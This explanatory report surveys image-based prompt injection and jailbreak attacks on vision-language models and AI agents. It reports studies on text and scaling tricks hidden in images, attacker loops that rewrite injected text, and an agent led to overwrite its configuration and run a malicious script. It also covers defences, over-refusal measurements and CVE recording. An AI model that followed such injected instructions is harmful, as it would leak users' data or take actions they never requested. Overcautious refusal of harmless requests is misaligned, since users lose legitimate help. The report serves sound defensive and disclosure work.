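In OpenAI's internal evaluation of indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, which means the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tested agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer against 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

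The number of attempts explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). The choice of attacks probably explains much of the rest. Agents that operate computers often work from screenshots, so some of Gray Swan's attacks may have reached the model as images, but the published rate does not separate these from the others.

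OpenAI chose the requests, grading and comparison models for its internal tests. It also retires tests once its models do too well on them, and warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. A common test is more useful for comparing companies. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applies one protocol to seven models from several developers. The tests include established jailbreak attacks and treat combined image and text input as a separate mode.

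### Repeat-After-Me

Outside researchers can attack commercial models through the same interfaces that paying customers use. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) did this with images of documents. In their prompt injection attack, an attacker who controls only the scan of a page adds a line of text to it, and the user then asks an honest question about the page.

This attack differs from a jailbreak in two ways that affect its difficulty. The user of a jailbreak wants the harmful answer, whereas here the image has to compete with the user's own request. But the action the attacker wants may be one that a user could reasonably request, such as paying a bill, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much. The model has to detect that the instruction did not come from the user.

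The experiment used 100 pages from DocVQA, a public collection of document images and questions about them, and tested two attack goals. In the first, the system prompt contained an invented person's private details, such as health conditions and financial events, and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the model's response contained the detail the attacker wanted. In the second, the model had access to a software tool that it was supposed to use only when the user explicitly asked. The attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right inputs. Both goals were scored by a fixed rule, which avoids the doubts about AI judges that affect most jailbreak experiments.

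Earlier attacks wrote an instruction in the image and relied on the model to put it ahead of the user's question. Repeat-After-Me instead exploits language models' tendency to continue a response the way it began. The model can do what the attacker wants and still answer the user. Another language model then rewrites the added text in response to the target's behaviour, producing 32 versions per round for up to 50 rounds, or at most 1,600 per document.

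The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "plain instruction" column shows results for an earlier method that describes the attacker's goal in ordinary language, and the "single version" column shows results for Repeat-After-Me without rewriting.

| Model | Private data, full attack | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, single version | Tool call, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
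| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 18 | 32 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 24 | 78 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 0 | 41 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82 | 1 | 29 | 85 |

Testing only one version of the text would have made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look nearly safe. Successful attacks on Claude took a median of 17 rounds of rewriting, compared with one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any test that uses a fixed set of attacks, including the fixed jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's system card, may therefore understate a model's vulnerability.

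The full rates allow far more tries than the five or ten in most laboratory attacks, and they count a document as a success if any try worked. An attacker could make those tries privately, because the same models are available to anyone, but the finished image would have to work in somebody else's conversation. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving the text they had developed to a different document with a different question. The success rate for tool calls was 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they developed the text on Claude Opus 4.7 and used it on GPT-5.5, the rate was 20%. These lower rates are better estimates of an attacker's chances against a stranger.

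#### Optimised pixels on the same tasks

The team also tried three methods that adjust an image's pixels using open models and rely on the image working on other models too. Two never succeeded on any of the six models. One of these was the team's own, which optimised images on three recent open models with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The third, from Ding and colleagues, appears to be their faint-overlay attack. It revealed private data at most 1% of the time and triggered tool calls at most 10% of the time.

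These results support Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that optimised images rarely transfer. They do not contradict Ding's team, who reported success at steering the answers of closed models, because producing an exact tool call is an unusually demanding goal. For these tasks, images containing readable text were more dangerous than optimised images.

#### How visible the text has to be

Anyone who looks at the page can read the added line. When the researchers made it blend almost completely into the background, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to 0% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack on the first two models therefore depends on nobody reading the page closely. This is realistic when an agent processes documents by itself, but less so when a person has just photographed a receipt.

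Seven simple defences reduced the success rates unevenly. Blurring the image by shrinking and then enlarging it cut the rate on GPT-5.5 to 4% but left it at 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a transcript of the page, marked as untrusted, gave the most consistent results, with rates of 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude and 5% on Gemini. The researchers had developed the images against undefended models, and an attacker who knew about a defence could adapt to it.

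The team also placed every image in the user's message. Images can also arrive as tool output, which models are trained to treat as less trustworthy than the user's message. The team expects the attack to work less well through tool output but did not test this. The commercial models in the study are no longer the newest. OpenAI's figures suggest that Astra resists prompt injection much better than its predecessors, but they do not show whether the improvement extends to text in images.

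#### An attack on a working agent

Another experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on its owner's devices and can answer messages in chat services such as Discord. OpenClaw surrounds messages from strangers with warnings to the model not to follow instructions in those messages. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel and played a stranger trying to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. An attack succeeded only if the model produced the exact file operation and no other output, so that nothing in the channel would alert the owner.

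With text alone, the attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a fixed text message and an optimised image, the success rates were 90% and 100%, respectively. This is unusually direct evidence that an image can strengthen an attack, because the text-only attacker had also searched at length for wording that would work.

OpenClaw loads these configuration files into its system prompt each time it starts, so it would treat a sentence inserted there by a stranger as an instruction from its owner until someone removed it. The researchers then sent one of their images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed the file, and a follow-up message got it to download and run a malicious script. This single demonstration shows that the whole attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against real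 agents.

### Instructions that appear when a picture shrinks

The line of text in Repeat-After-Me is visible, but security researchers have also attacked products with instructions that the user cannot see. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security research and consulting firm Trail of Bits describes how it made large pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the system has shrunk them.

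Shrinking an image destroys data hidden in its least significant bits (LSB), but in this attack it makes the hidden message appear as ordinary text that the image encoder can process. A user who inspects the file before uploading it sees a different picture from the one the model receives.

The affected products included Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line version of Gemini), Vertex AI Studio, the web and developer versions of Gemini, Google Assistant, and Genspark, another company's AI product. On some of them, including Gemini CLI, Trail of Bits used the hidden instructions to extract a user's data.

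This is also a prompt injection, as Trail of Bits describes it. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* calls it an indirect prompt injection and notes that image-scaling attacks on AI were known before Trail of Bits applied them to current products. The same trick could in principle hide a jailbreak from a filter that checks only the full-sized picture. But stealing a user's data is a different goal, and doing so doesn't show that a model would give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse.

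A disclosure of this kind proves that an attack was possible on particular products at a particular time. It can't show how often attackers use the method or how reliably it works, because researchers looking for a weakness have no reason to count failed attempts. But it covers parts of a product that most laboratory experiments leave out. In this case the weakness was in the software that prepares images, so a test that sent small pictures straight to the model would have missed it.

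### Use outside tests

Chen and colleagues, Trail of Bits, and the competition teams all ran their attacks as tests, so their results are not evidence that anyone has used a hidden-image jailbreak to cause harm. The two product attacks are also not jailbreaks.

Harm from a jailbreak is also harder to document than harm from an injection. If a picture makes an assistant overwrite a file or send out private data, the victim may notice, and the changed file and the picture are evidence. In a jailbreak, the user gets the answer they wanted and has no reason to report it. Even if the user later did something harmful, an investigator would need to connect the act to the conversation and show that a typed request could not have produced the same answer.

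The developer is best placed to find such cases because it can examine the conversations. OpenAI monitors accounts for signs of misuse involving biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and can restrict or ban those accounts. Some of its safety tests also use examples based on difficult conversations with real users, chosen because its models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these examples are not representative of average use, so they can't be used to work out how often real users obtain harmful answers, with or without a picture.

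## Experiments on defences

A company that runs a vision-language model can alter or check an image before the model processes it, make the model itself harder to jailbreak, or check the answer before the user sees it. Most published tests measure how many attacks a defence stops. Fewer measure how many harmless requests it blocks, or how well it works once the attacker knows about it.

In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. They ran four attacks on GPT-4o: FigStep, Multi-Modal Linkage, HIMRD (which splits the harmful meaning between the image and the typed text) and CS-DJ (which adds distracting pictures). They counted an attack as successful only if the response was harmful, addressed the request and gave enough detail. This strict rule may be why Multi-Modal Linkage did worse here than in its developers' tests.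 The table gives attack success rates in percent for eight of the defences.

| Defence | What it does | FigStep | Multi-Modal Linkage | HIMRD | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 | 23.0 |
| UniGuard | Alters the input | 6.3 | 49.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| ECSO | Replaces the image with text | 8.3 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies the input | 9.4 | 55.7 | 1.3 | 21.6 |
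| QGuard | Classifies the input | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 18.7 |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a warning to the prompt | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Classifies the output | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 18.4 |
| ShieldLM | Classifies the output | 9.1 | 56.3 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| MLLM-Protector | Classifies and rewrites the output | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 14.9 |

These figures cover only attacks, so a defence that blocked every request would get a perfect score.

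### Re-encoding and resizing

Many services re-encode and resize uploaded images anyway. This destroys LSB data and can weaken adversarial images, which also depend on small differences in pixel values.

JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency values. It then rounds each value *c* to a multiple of a step size *q*:

*c*′ = *q* · round(*c* / *q*).

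With a step of 10, a value of 37 becomes 40. If an attacker has raised the 37 to 39, that also becomes 40, and the change disappears. But if the attacker has raised a 34 to 36, the value becomes 40 instead of 30, so the change grows from 2 to 10. Lower quality settings use larger steps and erase more. Li and colleagues, who built Odysseus, describe steganography methods that write a message into the rounded values themselves. These methods hold less data than LSB steganography but withstand compression better.

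Results for adversarial images are mixed. *Seeing No Evil*, a 2026 paper on an image attack against Qwen-VL, reports that the attack had a low success rate after JPEG compression or blurring, while mild random noise made little difference. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) tested an older attack on the open model InstructBLIP and concluded that compression made it nearly ineffective. Its AdvBench results support this, since JPEG at quality 90 out of 100 lowered the success rate from 77.9% to 60.8%, about the same as the 62.1% for a picture without the attack. But on HarmBench the rate fell from 73.7% to 66.7%, compared with 56.3% for a picture without the attack, so more than half of the attack's effect survived.

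Light image processing may not be enough to stop an attack. *PrivMark* (2026) uses optimised pixel changes to stop models revealing private information from a photograph. The changes raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. The rate was still 71.2% after shrinking the image to 0.9 times its size, and 44.8% after JPEG compression at quality 90. An attacker's pixel changes could be just as durable.

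Attackers can also prepare for compression. In *DRIFT* (2026), JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the success rate of an attack on robot-control models to 2%. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, the rate recovered to 28.7%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), also about robots, used a diffusion model to generate attack images. Even at JPEG quality 10, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on another. Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, but both attacked models through their image input.

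Re-encoding blocks no requests, but it loses detail and can make small print illegible. It also does little against writing that is large enough to read. In the Repeat-After-Me experiments, the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro still worked more than half the time after blurring. UniGuard, which alters the input to counteract adversarial changes, also had little effect on the Multi-Modal Linkage attack.

### Reading the text in an image

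If an image contains readable text, an operator can transcribe it with software and run a text filter on the transcript. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Llama Guard 3 missed every request sent as an image. With a perfect transcript, it should catch as many requests as it did when they were typed, because it would receive the same words. This is an estimate, because none of the 13 defences that Jia and colleagues tested is a plain transcription filter.

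The ECSO defence has the model check its own response and, if necessary, answer again using a text description instead of the image. In tests, this halved the success rate of Multi-Modal Linkage but barely changed FigStep's. The few FigStep requests that still succeeded may have been ones that GPT-4o would also answer as typed text.

A transcription filter will wrongly block at least some of the harmless text that the underlying text filter blocks. It may also block text that people photograph but rarely type, such as a newspaper report of a bombing or the warning label on a bottle of bleach.

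An attacker who knows about the filter can mirror the text, encode it or replace it with picture puzzles. The filter also has to read the image at the size the model receives, or it will miss text that appears only when the image is shrunk.

### Classifiers that judge image and text together

A multimodal classifier checks whether the image and the typed message are safe in combination. In principle, it can catch a harmless-looking message that becomes harmful when paired with a particular image.

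*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in this role, including general-purpose models and purpose-built classifiers. To measure false alarms, it paired ordinary pictures with typed messages like those in known jailbreaks, so that only the wording looked suspicious. It also used ordinary questions about images. The table gives the percentage of inputs each model flagged as unsafe.

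| Model | FigStep | Multi-Modal Linkage | Harmless, suspicious wording | Harmless, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 93 | 37 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 95 | 25 | 1 |
| MultiGuard | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, fine-tuned | 74 | 94 | 19 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 | 78 | 43 | 46 | 17 |

MultiGuard caught every attack, but it also flagged 79% of inputs in which the researchers had replaced the harmful picture with a blank one. It was apparently responding to the typed wording, so an attacker might get past it by rewording the message. Gemini and MiMo had the best overall results, and neither flagged any input with a blank picture.

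Fine-tuning raised MiniCPM's detection of Multi-Modal Linkage from 0% to 94%, but made the model flag more harmless inputs. The training and test examples did not overlap, but they came from the same collection, so the improvement may not extend to attacks disguised in a new way. The models did worst on a set of examples whose text and image were harmless separately but dangerous together, catching an average of 39%.

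In *TVChain* (2026), Yu, Liang and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this weakness. They drew the objects and actions in a harmful request as separate numbered panels and had the model work out what the sequence meant. Llama Guard 3 Vision detected 82.7% of HADES attacks but 34.9% of the same requests in panels. For OpenAI's moderation service, detection fell from 94.9% to 15.6%. The typed text also changed, so the panels may not account for the whole drop.

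JailGuard alters an input in several ways and looks for inconsistent responses. Its detection rate fell much less, from 82.1% to 73.6%. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, its effect varied by attack. It cut the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.0% to 3.1% but left that of Multi-Modal Linkage at 56.1%.

### Safety training on images

Models may refuse harmful requests less reliably when they include images because the models' safety data is mostly text. If so, developers can add images to that data. VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 examples, pairs pictures with requests and suitable responses. More than half of the examples are safe, which should discourage a model from refusing every request that includes a picture.

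Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard. FigStep's success rate fell from 15.5% to 0%, and HIMRD's from 20.2% to 1.2%. Multi-Modal Linkage's rose from 0.7% to 1.1%, which they treat as a possible new weakness. The percentages fit a set of 1,500 requests, in which case successes rose from 10 to 17. The paper's text also gives different figures from its table. More importantly, LLaVA-1.5 is an old model that could hardly follow Multi-Modal Linkage even before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether VLGuard would protect a more capable model from it.

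The experiment did not measure wrongly refused requests. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports them for several models on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests paired with pictures that a model might mistake for something dangerous. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 23.7% of them, compared with 5.0% for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. More safety training is one possible reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

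Adversarial training goes further by generating new attacks during training. For adversarial images, the developer looks for model weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over requests of [ maximise over δ: −log *p*_θ(refusal | *x* + δ, *q*) ].

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step finds the pixel change δ that makes the model least likely to refuse request *q*, and the outer step adjusts the weights to make the model refuse anyway. Repeating these steps takes a lot of computation, and the model learns to resist only the kinds of change that the inner step searches. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that training against attackers can help a lot, but they include no separate figure for images.

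Trained refusals can still fail against a persistent attacker. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, trained an attacking model that improves both its strategy and its weights by learning which attempts succeed. On MM-SafetyBench, the model reached success rates of 81.0% on GPT-4o, 78.9% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 82.3% on Seed 2.0. These rates were up to 24.1 percentage points higher than those of the strongest attack that only revised individual prompts.

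### Warnings in the system prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can add a warning to its instructions, such as one telling it to check images for harmful requests before answering. AdaShield-S, which adds such a warning, cut FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o from 9.7% to 1.3% but left Multi-Modal Linkage's at 37.9%. A warning depends on the model recognising the harm, which is harder when the request is disguised.

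Warnings can also make a model too cautious. AdaShield-Adapt, a version that chooses a stricter or milder warning for each request, raised wrongful refusals on MOSSBench from 7.3% to 27.0% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 23.7% to 37.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. MOSSBench contains deliberately difficult cases, so the rates for everyday requests should be lower.

#### Typographic video

A warning written for still images may not cover video. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026), a paper from the CVPR computer vision conference, Wang, He and colleagues turned typographic images into short videos. Repeating one FigStep image over four frames raised the average success rate on five models from 25.9% to 28.6%. Repetition raised the average for only three of the six kinds of picture they tried, though the researchers conclude that models are more vulnerable to video. Their own attack,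 which words the request differently in each frame, reached 36.4%.

They then compared a warning that FigStep's developers wrote for typographic images with one they wrote themselves, which tells the model to examine video closely as a separate kind of input. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Warning | FigStep image | FigStep image repeated as video | Video with varied wording |
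|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 25.0 | 38.8 |
| Written for images | 8.1 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Written for video | 0.6 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

The warning for images worked about as well on the repeated image as on the original and failed only when the wording varied, so variation between frames seems to matter more than the video format. The video warning nearly eliminated both versions of FigStep, but about two-thirds of the previously successful dynamic attacks still worked, so the researchers overstate its success when they say that it neutralises them. They did not measure wrongful refusals or test attacks adapted to the new warning.

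Another test used fainter text laid over ordinary video. At 20% opacity, the attack succeeded 31.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 38.8% for solid text. Faint text could be harder for transcription software to read.

### Steering the answer and refusing selectively

A model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Some defences adjust these scores as the model writes, without retraining it. CoCa measures how the scores change when written safety principles are added to the prompt, and uses the difference to correct the scores. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut the HIMRD attack's success rate from 20.2% to 0.3%. In 2026, Wei and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal state to remove the shift that an image causes.

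SafeCoDe, the method that Liu, Xu and colleagues introduced, tries to make refusal selective. A question about how to run faster is harmless with a picture of a park, but it may need a warning if the picture shows the edge of a cliff. SafeCoDe first runs the model on the real picture *v* and on a noisy copy *ṽ*, and calculates

*z*′ = *z*(*v*) − α *z*(*ṽ*),

where *z* is the set of scores and α controls how much to subtract. Words that the model would have chosen whatever the picture showed lose some of their score. Another vision-language model then judges whether the question and picture are safe together. If they aren't, SafeCoDe adds a constant λ to the scores of words that begin a refusal, and if they are, it subtracts one.

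Adding λ to the logit of every refusal word multiplies the odds of refusal by *e*^λ. With λ = 3, for example, a 10% chance of starting with a refusal (odds of 1 to 9) rises to about 69% (odds of about 20 to 9). SafeCoDe adjusts only about the first five tokens, because the start of an answer usually determines whether the model refuses or complies.

With GPT-4o as the judge, SafeCoDe cut Qwen3-VL-32B's wrongful refusals on MOSSBench from 23.7% to 6.3%. The model also handled 37.0% of dangerous situations in ordinary chats correctly, up from 12.8%. Few defences improve both measures, although the model still mishandled most of the dangerous situations. In a separate test on LLaVA, SafeCoDe reduced FigStep's success rate to 0.4%. SafeCoDe's extra steps increased running time by 15% to 24%.

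Operators can't apply SafeCoDe to a closed model that doesn't expose its scores. The judge could also miss a disguised request for the same reasons any other classifier could. Multi-Modal Linkage might be a particular problem, because the model begins with a harmless decoding task and may not reach the harmful content until after the first five tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Checks on the output

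A model that answers a disguised request has already decoded it, and it normally writes the answer in plain language. A filter on the answer therefore has the same task whether the request was typed, mirrored, split across panels or hidden in pixel data.

The results for Multi-Modal Linkage on GPT-4o illustrate the advantage of checking outputs. The attack succeeded 55.7% of the time with Llama Guard 4 on the input, but only 19.9% with the older Llama Guard 3 on the output and 0.3% with MLLM-Protector. ShieldLM also checks the output, but the attack still succeeded 56.3% of the time. This does not match Jia and colleagues' description of attack success rates under ShieldLM as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%.

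An output check depends on how well its classifier recognises harmful answers. In the video study, Llama Guard 3 classified 25.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's responses to FigStep as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini classified 36.1% of them as harmful. If GPT-4o-mini's classifications were correct, a Llama Guard filter would have let many harmful answers through.

The effect of defences on harmless requests is also uncertain. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Self-Examination, in which a model judges whether its own answer is harmful. It raised the rate of wrongful refusals on MOSSBench from 7.3% to 19.0% for LLaVA-1.6 but lowered it from 23.7% to 11.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A check that only blocks answers can't reduce refusals, so either the method also changed how Qwen answered or the results varied between runs.

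An attacker who knows about an output check can try to conceal the answer as well as the request, as Odysseus does by having the model encode its answer. The operator could block any text that the filter can't read, but this would also block legitimate encoded files. If the answer is an image, the filter must be able to read images, which brings back the original problem of detecting content hidden in them.

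Some answers are harmful only in context. A filter can't judge "Yes, the second one" without the question, so it may need to check the request and answer together. If the request is hidden in an image, the filter then has to decode it. Prompt injections that trigger an ordinary-looking action, such as a payment, raise the same problem.

### Removing one attack or narrowing the gap

A "mitigation" listed in a vulnerability database for a hidden-image jailbreak may be a defence that blocks one attack or one that makes a model treat images more like text. Re-encoding an image removes LSB data but does not make the model any better at refusing harmful images. A warning about typographic images, or a classifier trained on the wording of known attacks, also blocks particular attacks and may fail when the attacker changes the format.

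Safety training on varied images and a classifier that analyses the image and text together can each narrow the gap. Transcribing text from the image narrows it only when that text is readable. Checking the model's output leaves the gap in place but limits the harm if the answer is readable.

A tester can check whether a defence narrows the gap between image and text jailbreaks by sending the same requests as text and in several kinds of image, including some that the defence's developers did not use. The gap has narrowed if the success rates for all the image versions fall towards the rate for text. A model with no gap can still be unsafe, because some models also comply with most disguised requests sent as text.

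## How official vulnerability systems record such attacks

Security teams learn which of their software needs repair largely from CVE records, the entries in an international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each record has its own identifier, such as CVE-2026-12491, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The system suits coding mistakes that a supplier can fix in a new version, but a hidden-image jailbreak usually involves no such mistake. An image attack that exposes someone's data could qualify for a record, but one that only gets a user an answer the model should have refused usually doesn't.

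### From a flaw to a record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) set out the procedure for recording vulnerabilities. CNAs are the organisations that may assign CVE identifiers. Many are suppliers that do so for their own products, and others are research groups, national response teams or bug-bounty providers.

When a researcher finds a flaw in a company's mail assistant, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most fitting scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. It must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a higher body, called a Root, makes that decision and can direct another CNA to assign the identifier. A CNA that discloses a vulnerability must publish the record within 72 hours and link to at least one public description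 of the flaw.

The record must name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, and it should identify the versions that contain a fix. CNAs normally choose the type from CWE, a companion list of weakness types. Most records also have a severity score from 0 to 10, which the CNA or another body calculates with a standard formula called CVSS.

In October 2026, GitLab published a record of a vulnerability in its AI agent. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert text into the agent's instructions and make it run commands in other people's names. GCVE's public database includes the record on its page for the CWE type *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The record gives the vulnerability a score of 7.3 and lists three ranges of affected versions, such as 19.4 before 19.4.2. An administrator can check the installed version against these ranges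 and upgrade if necessary.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain why it matters whether a flaw has a CVE identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) accepts only flaws that have one. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD. Commercial scanners also tend to match software versions to CVE records. Security teams can therefore overlook a flaw that has no identifier, even if researchers know it well.

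### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means leaking data, tampering with data or systems, or stopping them from working. It also covers conditions that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session causes none of the harms in the first part of the CVE definition of a vulnerability. Nobody else's data leaks, no file changes and the service keeps running. The second part, which covers violations of a security policy, fits better because the user has broken the developer's rules. But it is debatable whether a ban on weapon instructions is a security policy, since developers impose it because of what people might do with the instructions. The CVE Program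 leaves such decisions largely to the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). It tells them to accept a supplier's view that a vulnerability exists, and to assign an identifier if they can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort. They can refuse an identifier if they see no security impact, but not solely because the product uses AI.

Under another rule, CNAs should not normally treat a way of avoiding detection as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern it missed. Llama Guard 3 checks only text, so its failure to catch any of the harmful requests that researchers sent as images would not qualify. The same failure might qualify if a filter's supplier had advertised it as catching harmful text in images.

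OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other matters of model behaviour, and OpenAI asks people to report these through separate channels. OpenAI also generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so a hidden-image jailbreak of ChatGPT is excluded on both grounds. Even if an image were used to steal a ChatGPT user's data, which OpenAI would treat as a security problem, the flaw would probably get no CVE record if it were on OpenAI's servers.

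OpenAI assigns vulnerability identifiers mainly to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act on. Its policy on servers differs because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs them.

### Which version is affected

Unlike GitLab's customers, users of a hosted chatbot generally don't know which version they are using, because the provider can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users can't readily see the versions of such services and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider has fixed it.

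The CVE rules let a record identify a product by date instead of version, and the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must add a tag if every affected product exists only as a hosted service. But the date of a successful attack is a poor substitute for a version number. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a chatbot with an image on 3 March and fails with the same image on 10 March. The provider may have updated the model or added a filter, or the attack may work only one time in five and have failed by chance. If the provider tests different versions on different customers, the researcher may also have attacked a different version each day.

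When a model's weights are public, as with Qwen3-VL-8B, anyone can download the same files and test exactly the model that a paper describes. A vulnerability record could name the affected weights precisely, and it would stay useful after the developer released a successor, because people keep running old copies. The record would still need to describe how the model was run, since the system prompt and image resizing can change whether an attack succeeds.

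CNAs also have to decide how many records one attack should get. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get one identifier, while products that don't share code should normally each get their own. The typographic attack FigStep works to some degree on models from many developers. Under this rule, each developer's model would probably need its own record, because each developer can retrain its model independently.

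As an exception, the rules require a single identifier for all products that rely on the same specification or function if nobody can use it securely. Spring and colleagues give the example of MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of files. Researchers learned to make different files with the same fingerprint, and this weakness received one identifier, although many products used MD5. The evidence doesn't yet support treating the usual way of feeding images to a language model as a shared weakness of this kind, since models with broadly similar designs differ greatly in how often they follow the same image attack.

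### What counts as fixed

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less damaging. By this standard, most defences against hidden-image jailbreaks are mitigations. Safety training on images makes the model less likely to comply, and an output filter blocks some of the answers, but neither removes an identifiable piece of faulty code.

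It is also hard to tell whether a mitigation has worked. In *CWE-1427*, its entry on prompt injection, MITRE recommends running the same test several times, because a model's answers vary, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. MITRE also warns that developers who tighten a system prompt need to test thoroughly and monitor continuously to confirm that the dangerous behaviour is gone.

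Suppose testers try an attack 100 times after a repair and it never works. If the attack's true success rate were 3% per try, and the tries were independent, all 100 would still fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of nearly 3%. At 3%, an attacker who made 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

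The calculation covers only the exact image the testers used. An attacker can also keep changing the image until it works, as in the Repeat-After-Me experiments. To meaningfully call a jailbreak fixed, a supplier would have to state a success rate, the number of tries, the set of attacks and the judge. The required fields of a CVE record have no place for these.

CNAs can assign an identifier to a vulnerability even if no fix exists. They may also treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, so each partial fix for a jailbreak could lead to another record. For example, if a developer trained a model to refuse mirrored text and someone then jailbroke it with rotated text, the CNA would have to decide whether this was the old flaw or a new one.

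Flaws in image processing are much easier to describe. The Trail of Bits attack, for example, depended on how products shrink large images. A vendor can change the resizing method or show users the shrunken image, and a tester can check whether the old attack image still produces readable text. This flaw is in a specific component and has a specific fix, although the model would still follow the same instructions if they arrived another way.

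### The type of weakness

CWE-1427, which MITRE added to its list of weakness types in November 2024, is the closest type for prompt injection. It covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that means the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection, in which a program treats data as a command.

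This CWE type fits hidden-image attacks only loosely. MITRE warns that a different type might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. A hidden-image jailbreak belongs to the first category, and a malicious picture in somebody's inbox is an example of the second. In a jailbreak, the model may correctly distinguish the user's words from the developer's and still comply with a request it should refuse, in which case separating them more clearly would not help.

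The recommended fixes are also designed for text. MITRE rates removing misleading or dangerous characters from user input as highly effective. Software can do this to a typed message, but with a photograph of a handwritten request it must first recognize the characters in the image.

CNAs use CWE-1427 more freely than MITRE's comment suggests. GCVE's page listed 19 records under it in October 2026. One concerns MoviePilot, an open-source program whose AI agent could pick up malicious instructions from web pages or file descriptions and run commands on the host computer. The CNA chose CWE-1427 even though these are third-party sources.

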